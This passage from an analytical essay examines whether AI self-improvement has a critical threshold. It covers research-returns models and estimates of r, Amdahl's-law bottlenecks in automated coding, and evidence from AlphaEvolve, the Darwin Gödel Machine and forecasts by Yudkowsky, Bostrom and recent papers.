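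Yudkowsky replied that the difference was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs or changes its own structure. He thought this and the advantage accumulated from earlier wins explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs would accumulate more advantage than teams of people with tools.

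Yudkowsky is right that there is a real difference. A better text editor helped Engelbart's researchers write but didn't improve their ability to think, while an AI could produce a better thinker. The gains could still spread beyond one place, though. Hanson listed conditions that narrow the gap between the best competitor and the others, including leaked information, shared standards and dependence on one another's products. He thought leaks were the main reason farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than earlier transitions. Even if AIs improved themselves as readily as Yudkowsky expected, leaks could make the industry supercritical without making any single company supercritical.

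*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, draws the boundary in three places. In the smallest loop, AI improves software. A larger loop adds chip design, and the largest adds robots that build chip factories. The paper gives rough odds of 50 percent that progress would accelerate with the software loop alone, 75 percent with chip design added, and 90 percent with all three, leaving out human obstacles such as regulation. A wider boundary makes a k above one more likely, but it also lengthens the generations, because training a new AI takes about three months and building a factory takes years.

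Money also links the loops. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) modelled a loop in which better AI raises output, output pays for more chips and data, and these produce better AI. Output in their equations can mean a whole economy's output or one company's revenue. They consider it self-evident that the company version is already happening, since a company that earns more from AI can buy more chips. So a company could leak all its ideas and still pull ahead if it collected the revenue.

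### Research returns

Economists replace the count of improvements with growth rates. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the standard version, which adapts a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ·A^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β is positive and measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as A rises.

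The feedback enters through L. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes it as a loop with two halves: better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. Once AIs do all the research, doubling their efficiency lets twice as many of them run on the same chips. Labour is then L = CA, where C is the available computing power. Putting this into the equation, holding C fixed and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

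(dA/dt)/A = δC^λ·A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The *research returns*, r = λ/β, combine the two exponents, and growth accelerates when r is above one. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, a different number that exceeds one under the same condition.)

The ratio λ/β also has a practical meaning. Suppose human researchers do all the work, their number grows at a steady rate g_L, and software efficiency grows at a steady rate g_A. In Jones's equation, A can grow steadily only if L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, so λg_L = βg_A and

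r = λ/β = g_A/g_L

So r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Anyone with good records of human research could estimate r before AIs take over the work, as long as AIs would face the same difficulties.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold with AIs that write papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AIs. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If they take three and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the work needed for each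 doubling grows by less than a factor of two. The examples correspond to an r of about 0.63 and 1.7.

If λ = 1, meaning researchers never duplicate one another's work, each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, because the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(1 − 1/r) whenever A doubles.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Fifth doubling, if the first takes a month | Factor by which a small percentage lead changes per doubling |
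|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 16 months | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 100 days | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 month | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 12 days | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 5 days | 1.59 |

The formula treats r as a constant, but Eth and Davidson expect r to fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of a fixed stock of hardware. Ord adds that growth can keep accelerating towards a vertical line on the graph only if the time each loop takes also shrinks towards zero.

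### What the line at one separates

In a pile without a source, the reaction dies out if k is below one, but an r below one has a much milder effect. With r = 0.7, the software keeps improving forever, but each doubling takes about a third longer than the one before. If the first doubling took a month, Eth and Davidson calculate that the software would be around 30 times as efficient within a year. They compare this very roughly with the yearly progress of leading AI systems in early 2025, when hardware and spending were also growing.

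The difference arises because a neutron disappears when a nucleus absorbs it, while an improvement stays in the software and keeps helping with research, so it acts as a permanent source. Jones's equation has no equivalent of neutron leakage or of heat escaping from a fire, so A can't fall, and there is no ignition point below which growth dies out.

When r is below one, the percentage lead from a one-off boost fades. Suppose outside help doubles A overnight, at a time when a doubling takes a month. Growth in this model depends only on A, so the boosted AI has skipped one month and stays a month ahead of its old course. As doublings take longer, a month's progress becomes a smaller percentage gain. With r = 0.7, when the unboosted software reaches 32 times its starting level, the boosted software is at 38 times that level, so the lead has shrunk from 100 percent to 19 percent. With r = 1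 the boosted software stays twice as efficient, and with r above one the ratio keeps growing.

The last column of the table, which describes this fading, is the closest thing in the model to a multiplication factor. If one doubling counts as a generation, a small percentage lead is multiplied each generation by 2^(1 − 1/r), which is above one exactly when r is. In that sense one is the dividing line for both r and k, but r separates growth that slows from growth that accelerates, while k separates a reaction that dies from one that grows.

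The choice of scale matters here, as it did for Chalmers's thesis. In the example with r = 0.7, the lead shrank as a percentage but grew from 1 unit of efficiency to 6. If we count improvements in these units, a boost keeps producing more than itself whenever r is above 0.5, so the dividing line becomes 0.5. Economists reasonably prefer percentages because they care about whether the growth rate rises, but one is the dividing line partly because of that choice.

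### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson took most of their figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In image recognition, algorithms became twice as efficient about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch used the number of researchers in that field as the research input and got a median r of 1.4, with 90 percent of the probability between 0.8 and 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common method of optimisation), 1.6 for how efficiently AIs use data when learning by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divided a median improvement of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. This gave an r of 4, which they advise treating especially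 cautiously.

They then adjusted these figures by judgement. Training efficiency leaves out gains from better prompting and from tools added after training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities might raise it by a similar factor. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4. But computing power grew throughout the period, and some of the progress may have come from running more and larger experiments, so they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware is held fixed. The measured values already fell on both sides of one, and the adjustments are as large as the differences between those values but rest on far less data.

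*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate of r. Tadepalli estimated how fast the computing needed to run a model of fixed ability is falling, because this determines how many AI researchers can run on a given number of chips. His main source was a 2025 estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, who used scores on a graduate-level science test and inferred the decline from the prices of freely downloadable models. Their estimate covered few models and a short period, so Tadepalli combined it with three others based on training. On average, efficiency doubled 1.33 times a year, while staff at leading AI companies doubled about 1.24 times a year, so r is 1.07. Tadepalli also collected earlier estimates by Davidson and Houlden, by Erdil and colleagues, and by Ho and Whitfill.

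| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several fields, adjusted by judgement | none given | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed hardware |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Image recognition and similar tasks | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Image recognition and similar tasks | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
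| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Language models and staff at AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one of these single-field ranges lies entirely above one, and none lies entirely below it. Several of the central values come from the same field, so their agreement is also less impressive than it looks. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds the same spread around one and attributes much of it to poor measures of both research input and output.

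The value of r depends heavily on the data used. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to 10-fold a year, for all the methods that go into a model. Dividing each by the growth in staff that Tadepalli used gives values of r from 0.47 to 2.7. How to measure research input is just as debatable. Cunningham and colleagues would count computing power as well as people, weighting each by what companies spend on it, and they cite growth in the total number of AI chips of about 3.3-fold a year. If staff were a third of the input and computing the rest, and research computing grew as fast as the total, Tadepalli's r would fall from 1.07 to 0.85.

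There is even less evidence for the duplication exponent λ. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a LessWrong post about a formal model of such an explosion, could find no justification for its estimate of the diminishing returns to parallel labour. Half the inputs to one of its other estimates came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess. The commenter worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. That worry also applies to the table above, where two decimal places suggest a precision that nobody has.

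Tadepalli also questions whether a single r is enough. Treating research as a quantity of labour implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AIs can do only some research tasks, and progress depends on two returns. The first is the efficiency return of 1.07. The second measures how fast the share of tasks that only people can do is shrinking. He estimated it at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, from the growing length of the software tasks that AIs can complete. Both returns must exceed one, because the tasks left to people limit progress if that share shrinks too slowly, and a fixed number of chips has to cover ever more tasks if efficiency improves too slowly.

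Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the plausible range of each input, and both returns exceeded one in 49 percent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the result depends on the ranges he chose. In 80 percent of the draws efficiency was the lower of the two returns, so r, whose value is uncertain, matters more than the other return. Neither condition accounts for a shortage of computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) derives a much stricter condition for the case where researchers cannot make up for that shortage.

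All these values of r describe what would happen once AIs did the research. While people still do much of it, doubling the efficiency of AI software less than doubles the total research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by the percentage rise in research effort from a one percent rise in software efficiency, and compare the product with one. When AIs do all the work, that percentage is one, so the product equals r. If it were 0.3, even an r of 2 would give a product of only 0.6. In a rough calculation for 2026, they found that each one-point gain on Epoch's index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They put the actual figure at around 9 percent since AI coding agents arrived, and thought it was rising.

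## Could skill at writing code be enough to cross the threshold?

AI systems have taken over more of the coding than of any other part of AI research, and an AI would also use coding to change its own program. If coding skill alone could raise k above one, the threshold would be low, and an AI could cross it while still being a poor scientist. People argued that this might be possible before any AI could write useful code. Since 2025, several groups have built systems that test parts of the argument.

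### The narrow programmer

The machine I. J. Good described in 1965 would surpass every person at every intellectual activity. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that an intelligence explosion could start from a much less capable system. Natural selection has no foresight, no model of the world and no ability to do computer science research. It only mutates genes at random, recombines them and keeps what survives. Yet it produced human intelligence, so a process that designs minds can be far less intelligent than the minds it designs.

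Natural selection is also slow. By the standard formulas that Yudkowsky cites, a gene that gives a 3 percent advantage has about a 6 percent chance of spreading through the whole population. If it does, it takes some 875 generations in a population of half a million. A programmer who finds a 3 percent improvement can install it the same day. Natural selection also didn't use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutations, whereas an AI could use each improvement to search for the next one.

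Yudkowsky thought that a sped-up AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* might raise itself to the human level if it were disproportionately good at programming. Chess programs had already shown that a machine can be excellent at one thing and useless at everything else. He also considered a programming AI with less general intelligence than a mouse.

His case depends on the idea that a larger search can make up for being less intelligent. Natural selection was an unintelligent search, but it went through something like 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. Human researchers had searched intelligently for sixty years without starting an explosion, but they had tried few designs. An AI might search less intelligently than people but try many more designs.

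The difficulty is the amount of search required. Suppose an AI tested one design a second on each of a million computers for ten years. It would test about 3 × 10¹⁴ designs, so even on the lowest estimate it would have to search about 3 × 10¹⁵ times as efficiently as natural selection did. Foresight might make it that efficient. Engineers invented the wheel, which natural selection has hardly ever done, because they could imagine the whole design before any part of it worked. But then the AI's success would depend mostly on its foresight, and the example of natural selection doesn't show how much foresight is enough.

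Yudkowsky was cautious about this. Researchers had repeatedly built programs that searched more widely than any equally intelligent predecessor, and none had set off an intelligence explosion. He therefore put the chance that the next such program would do so at much less than 50 percent, but thought it much more likely that one of them would within some decades.

### Programs that stopped improving

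An optimizing compiler translates a program into machine code and makes it run faster. A compiler is also a program, so a programmer can run it on its own source code, and then run the faster compiler on that code again. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) suggests that the first pass might make the compiler 20 percent faster and the second 3 percent, with the gain soon falling to zero.

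The gains stop because a compiler may change only how fast a program runs, not what it does, so a faster compiler applies the same optimizations as a slower one. Gains can continue if the compiler normally runs out of time before trying all its optimizations. Suppose the first pass makes it 20 percent faster, which lets it do 20 percent more optimizing in the time allowed. The total gain rises from 20 percent to 24, then 24.8, and never passes 25. This is source multiplication with k = 0.2, since 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

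Yampolskiy distinguishes ordinary self-improvement, which soon meets diminishing returns, from recursive self-improvement, of which he knew no working example in 2015.

The nearest attempt at self-improving AI was probably EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It used rules of thumb, including rules for changing rules, which could also change themselves. For instance, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. EURISKO designed fleets that won a championship in the war game Traveller, though Lenat helped by weeding out bad rules. It then ran out of useful changes to make, even though it had access to its own rules.

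Yudkowsky used the compiler to describe what the world would be like if he were wrong about the threshold being low. In that world, he wrote, mice would do no better than chance at modifying mice, and people would have to keep supplying the improvements until the AI could do computer science about as well as they can. John von Neumann had suggested something similar in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, saying that machines below a critical size build machines worse than themselves, while those above it may build ever more complex ones. Yudkowsky's median guess was that starting an explosion would take much more than a better compiler, but significantly less than a fast machine with von Neumann's ability.

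He also described how a stuck process might look from outside. Researchers would build rather dumb, specialised AIs that made real gains by improving themselves but all stalled at about the same level. He thought, with little confidence, that this pattern might indicate a single missing piece rather than a permanent limit.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

Coding is only part of AI research. People also choose questions, wait for experiments to run, and work out what the results mean. If only the coding gets faster, the other work increasingly limits how fast the research can go.

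Let p be the share of research time that goes on coding, and let s be the factor by which coding speeds up. The other work still takes 1 − p, and coding now takes p/s, so research as a whole speeds up by

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes 80 percent of research time and becomes ten times faster, the same research takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the other 20 percent would remain, so research could never go more than five times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

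| Coding's share of the work | Coding 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 30 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80 percent | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 95 percent | 1.9 | 6.9 | 12.2 | 20 |

A fivefold speedup would still be large, but how the feedback weakens as research nears that ceiling matters more for crossing the threshold than the ceiling itself. With p = 0.8, the first 1 percent increase in coding speed makes research 0.8 percent faster. Once coding is ten times faster, another 1 percent increase makes research only 0.29 percent faster.

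Under Cunningham and colleagues' condition from the previous section, progress accelerates if r multiplied by a percentage of this kind is greater than one. Suppose that r is 1.5, that the AI improves only at coding, and that coding speed rises in step with the efficiency of AI software. The product starts at 1.2, so progress accelerates at first. The acceleration soon ends, because the product falls to one when coding speed has doubled and to 0.43 when it has risen tenfold.

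### The automated coder as a milestone

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a fictional company that has a "superhuman coder" by March 2027. This is an AI that does the work of the best human engineers much faster and more cheaply. The company runs the equivalent of 50,000 copies of its best human coder at thirty times human speed, but its algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold, which the scenario attributes to bottlenecks and diminishing returns on coding labour. Under Amdahl's law, making coding almost instantaneous would speed up the whole process fourfold if coding had been 75 percent of the work.

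The superhuman coder in *AI 2027* is a step towards the threshold but does not cross it. The company keeps its human engineers because the AIs are still weak at research judgement. With code now easy to produce, it builds training exercises for the skills the AIs lack, and a superhuman AI researcher follows some months later.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, has kept this order in its later forecasts. In its late-2025 model, coding is automated first and research judgement second, and whether progress then feeds on itself depends heavily on how fast that judgement improves. The group forecasts a separate date for the "automated coder", an AI that could replace a leading developer's entire coding staff, because it should speed up everything after it, but the group doesn't claim that it guarantees an explosion.

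### Where the arithmetic fails

Amdahl's law applies only if researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions. Faster coding can change which experiments are worth running. Suppose a team can answer a question with a crude experiment that takes one day to program and nine days to run, or with an efficient one that takes 20 days to program and one day to run. The team chooses the crude version because it takes 10 days instead of 21.

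If programming then becomes ten times faster, the crude experiment takes 9.1 days and the efficient one takes three, so the team switches and gets its answer 3.3 times sooner. A prediction based on the team's old habits, when coding took a tenth of its time, would have been a speed-up of at most 1.11 times. The speed-up can also exceed such a prediction when researchers build tools or run checks that weren't worthwhile before, or when the AI's programming improves its other skills, as in *AI 2027*, because the remaining 20 or 25 percent then shrinks too.

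The law can also overestimate the speedup. If people already write code while their experiments run, faster coding may save no time. Code that someone has to read, test and repair adds to the work that has not sped up. How far these effects cancel out is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a laboratory short of programmers and one short of chips.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini language models to improve programs. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve is one of the clearest cases of an AI's code improving the AI that wrote it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. The new code sped up the multiplication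 by 23 percent and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

The gap between the two figures is an example of Amdahl's law. If the software ran 1.23 times as fast, it saved about 19 percent of its own running time. For that saving to be 1 percent of total training time, the software must have taken up only about 5 percent of training, so even making it infinitely fast would have cut training time by only about 5 percent.

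The saving went back into the models that AlphaEvolve runs on, which completed a feedback loop. For the gains to compound, a Gemini model that takes 1 percent less time to train would also have to help AlphaEvolve find another saving of about the same size that it would otherwise have missed. Google DeepMind reported one saving and no further savings that resulted from it. At 1 percent each, it would take 69 successive savings to halve the training time.

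The savings in people's time were larger. AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise this kind of software from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. It also found a scheduling rule that continuously recovers 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. It also reported that the system had found better rules for managing fast memory in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. The update included no new figure for Gemini's training.

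The lack of newer figures is weak evidence, since Google has commercial reasons not to publish them. Still, the known pattern looks more like a search that has already found most of the easy gains in well-optimised code than like a chain reaction. According to the same update, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Gains are presumably easier to find in code that fewer specialists have worked on.

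People also do a good deal of the work around AlphaEvolve. According to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, the user supplies the question, the criteria for a good answer and a first solution. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One run tried about 2,500 designs. The researchers typically built a test environment, tried a small run, worked out why the results were worse on data the system had not optimised for, fixed that, started a larger run, and then dealt with new computing bottlenecks. AlphaEvolve automated the search, but the researchers still had to decide what to search for and check whether the score meant anything.

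### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program people give it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) presents a coding agent that rewrites itself. The agent is a language model plus software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. Only the software changes, while the language model stays fixed. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues' agent tests its changes instead of requiring a proof.

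The system begins with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. A separate model reads the logs of the parent's failures and proposes one new feature, which the parent then writes into a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and keeps it if it can still edit code. After 80 attempts, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. On the full set of tasks in Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

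To find out whether self-improvement mattered, Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with the original agent making all the changes instead of the improved agents. The search still produced better agents. Two other variants changed how the system chose parents. The Polyglot scores in the table are for the smaller set of 50 tasks that guided the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
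|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20 percent | 14 percent |
| Full system | 50 percent | 38 percent |
| Original agent makes all changes | 39 percent | 28 percent |
| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7 percent | 30 percent |
| No archive, always changes the latest agent | 23 percent | 14 percent |

On SWE-bench, the original agent alone accounts for 19 of the 30 points gained. Using improved agents to make the changes added the other 11, so feeding the gain back helped. The improved agents also broke their successors less often. In the full system, 51 percent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the original agent made the changes.

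Source multiplication gives a rough estimate of the feedback's strength. If the 19 points are what a steady source would produce and the 30 points are the amplified total, then 1/(1 − k) = 30/19, so k is about 0.37. The Polyglot scores give about 0.42. Neither value should carry much weight, because percentages of tasks solved are a poor unit, the searches may not have finished, and chance affects each score. But they suggest that k is well below one. The version without an archive shows how easily such a process stalls, since a single bad change handicaps everything that follows.

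The fixed language model also limits how far the system can improve. Zhang and colleagues name retraining it as a future step, which would lengthen each cycle from hours to weeks or months. Some of what the agents found also helped with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the starting software solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved software solved 59.5 percent. On Polyglot, the evolved software was barely ahead with the newer model, at 36.8 percent against 35.6 percent for the starting software.

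The design rests on an assumption central to the narrow-programmer argument, that an agent which writes better code is also better at improving agents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption outside programming. It took agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine had evolved to review papers and design rewards for robots, and used them to build graders for olympiad mathematics. In 50 attempts these agents produced almost no improvement, so they had not gained a general skill at improving agents.

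*Hyperagents* introduces a system in which an agent can rewrite its own code, including the instructions for making improvements. Agents from this system did carry a skill over to mathematics grading, including habits such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts and tracking performance. On some tasks, part of the early gain came from learning to give answers in the required format, because the starting agent scored zero for failing to do so. On programming, the new system did about as well as the old one, going from 14 to 34 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks in the same number of attempts. The ability to rewrite the improvement instructions therefore didn't visibly speed up growth in programming, where the narrow-programmer argument most depends on it. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

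*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes other successors that changed the search, including Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants. Judging agents by their descendants comes closer to measuring k, because an agent with a mediocre score may still lead to many improvements.

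### AI-written code and what comes of it

Companies use coding agents at a far larger scale than in these experiments. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Some of this code presumably helps build later versions of Claude, so here too the output feeds back into the process that produced it.

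The figure measures a share of the code, however, and two very different situations would produce it. If the total amount of code had stayed the same, Anthropic's engineers would now be writing about a fifth as much as before. If they were writing as much as ever, the total would have grown almost fivefold. Neither case reveals how much faster research went. If the code that Claude took over had once filled 30 percent of the engineers' time, and now cost them nothing, the speed-up would be 1.4. Any time they spent reviewing it would bring that down. A share also can't compound, since it stops at 100 percent. (Anthropic has since begun to publish an index of how much of its research Claude leads, which comes closer to the point.)

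Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared how much code developers produce with how much software reaches users. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that they found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. If coding went 2.8 times faster and releases came out 1.3 times faster, then by Amdahl's law, coding would be about 36 percent of the work of producing a release. This figure is only illustrative, because 180 percent is the top of a range and activity is not the same as speed. If the typical rise in activity was 60 percent, the implied share would be about 62 percent.

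The study provides little evidence about whether AI improvements compound, because most software, such as accounting programs, doesn't help anyone build a better coding agent. It does show that a large increase in coding can produce only a modest increase in finished products, even in software, where the work most obviously consists of writing code. An AI laboratory could see a larger gain if many of its experiments were waiting for programmers, or a smaller one if they were waiting for chips.

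## Does the threshold lie at human-level research ability?

Most writers who expect a threshold place it above coding skill, at an AI that could do all the work of AI research. They disagree about how good such an AI would have to be. In 1965 I. J. Good set the threshold at a machine better than people at everything, whereas recent papers set it at an AI that matches expert AI researchers and is cheap to copy.

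### Good's machine and the fast von Neumann

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Good's reasoning uses only one of the abilities in the definition, designing machines. A machine that outdid everyone at that could take the same step even if it were bad at poetry and negotiation. Yudkowsky called Good's condition sufficient but far more than necessary, and thought it might distract people from weaker conditions that would probably be enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stated a weaker one in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*: "We don't need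 to automate everything—just AI research."

Even "sufficient" may be too generous, because the gains could shrink with each new machine, as in Chalmers's model with a slope of 0.9.

Yudkowsky looked for the most capable AI that could exist before an intelligence explosion began. He imagined an AI with John von Neumann's ability working on computer science, fast enough to follow longer chains of reasoning than any earlier designer and running in enough copies to explore more of them at once. This "fast parallel von Neumann" would try more and better improvements than people have. If it couldn't build anything better than itself, people couldn't either. He therefore treated it as a practical upper bound on the threshold, if an explosion is possible at all.

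That proviso matters because in Yudkowsky's own "fizzle" scenario, millions of von Neumanns accomplish only logarithmically more than one. If each tenfold increase in their number adds the same amount of work, going from one to a million adds only six times as much as going from one to ten. So the upper bound limits where a threshold could be but doesn't show that there is one.

Yudkowsky's median estimate lies between this bound and an improved compiler. He thought the threshold was unlikely to sit exactly at either end, and because the range between them seemed wide, he expected the parts near the ends to be narrow. He admitted that this estimate rests mostly on ignorance. The estimate also depends on how one measures ability. If the range ran from an AI that can finish one-hour projects to one that can finish 10,000-hour projects, the midpoint would be about 5,000 hours on a linear scale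 but 100 hours on a logarithmic one.

The estimate also assumes a project that lets its AI change itself freely. A more careful project might require the AI to prove that each change preserves its goals, which would take considerably more skill in computer science. This requirement works like a cadmium strip, which increases the amount of uranium a pile needs. Yudkowsky worried that careful projects would lose time relative to careless ones, even if the careful projects had more hardware or better researchers.

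### Bostrom's pre-criticality phase and crossover

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed a term from reactor physics to name the first phase of a scenario. In this "pre-criticality phase", researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself but relies on its programmers for most of the work. The phase ends when the seed AI becomes better at AI design than the programmers. Bostrom wrote that when the AI improves itself after that point, it also gets better at making further improvements, and an intelligence explosion results.

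Elsewhere in the book he defined a "crossover", the point beyond which a system's own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's does. An AI could pass either point without passing the other. A single seed AI might be a better designer than any of its thousand programmers and still contribute less than they do together. A million copies of an AI that was a worse designer than any of the programmers might contribute more than all of them.

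Both points differ from the point at which k passes one. If people add S improvements in every generation and k is below one, the total settles at S/(1 − k) improvements per generation. People supply S of these, so their share is 1 − k and the AI's share is k. The AI therefore supplies more than half of the improvements once k passes 0.5. At k = 0.6, the AI would have passed Bostrom's crossover, but progress would still die away if people stopped contributing.

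Being a better designer than people doesn't guarantee a k above one either. Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as "optimization power" (the amount of skilled effort) divided by "recalcitrance" (the difficulty of further progress). Suppose an AI does all the work on itself, its effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance rises with the square of its intelligence. When its intelligence has risen tenfold, it applies ten times the effort to a problem a hundred times as hard, so it improves at a tenth of its former speed. Bostrom's explosion therefore also requires recalcitrance to rise slowly enough. He gave reasons to think it might, but could not measure recalcitrance.

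The crossover is hard to observe because someone has to judge whether the AI or the researcher made each improvement. If a researcher chooses an idea and an agent writes and runs the test, people could reasonably disagree about which one to credit. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views of the AI tools researchers use now. Some observers see the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others compare the tools with modern programming languages or spreadsheets.

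### Expert ability at today's running costs

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives the current version of the argument. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They estimate that if AI systems reached expert level in AI research and cost about as much to run as present systems, a single leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs now.

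The estimate is a short division. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, where a token is a word or part of a word. In tests of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper takes as one researcher's working day. Dividing gives

10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of two million to 200 million.

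This figure includes all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, even the part that serves its customers. It also uses token counts from models that weren't experts, and an expert might have to think for much longer. But even if an expert-level AI needed a thousand times as many tokens, the company could still run 20,000 of them. The argument therefore depends far more on the assumption that AI reaches expert ability than on the assumption about how many tokens it would need.

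The paper adds that this workforce would keep growing. The price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, partly because of better hardware. If better software alone kept prices falling at those rates, the number of AI researchers would grow a hundredfold in about two years at the slowest rate and eight months at the fastest. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

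AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. This has been offered as evidence that more researchers would matter, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a project spends half its time on people's work and half waiting for experiments. Making the people ten times slower would make the project take 5.5 times as long, but making them ten times faster would make it only about 1.8 times as fast.

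Expert ability therefore isn't itself the dividing line between slowing and accelerating growth. In the paper, once AIs do all the research, which of the two occurs depends on the research returns, r, discussed earlier. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for explosive growth that doesn't include any level of ability. In its model, automation can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas in two ways: advances in one field speed up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce explosive growth even if some tasks remained hard to automate. On these accounts, matching people at everything would be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to cross the threshold.

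### Interns, researchers and successors

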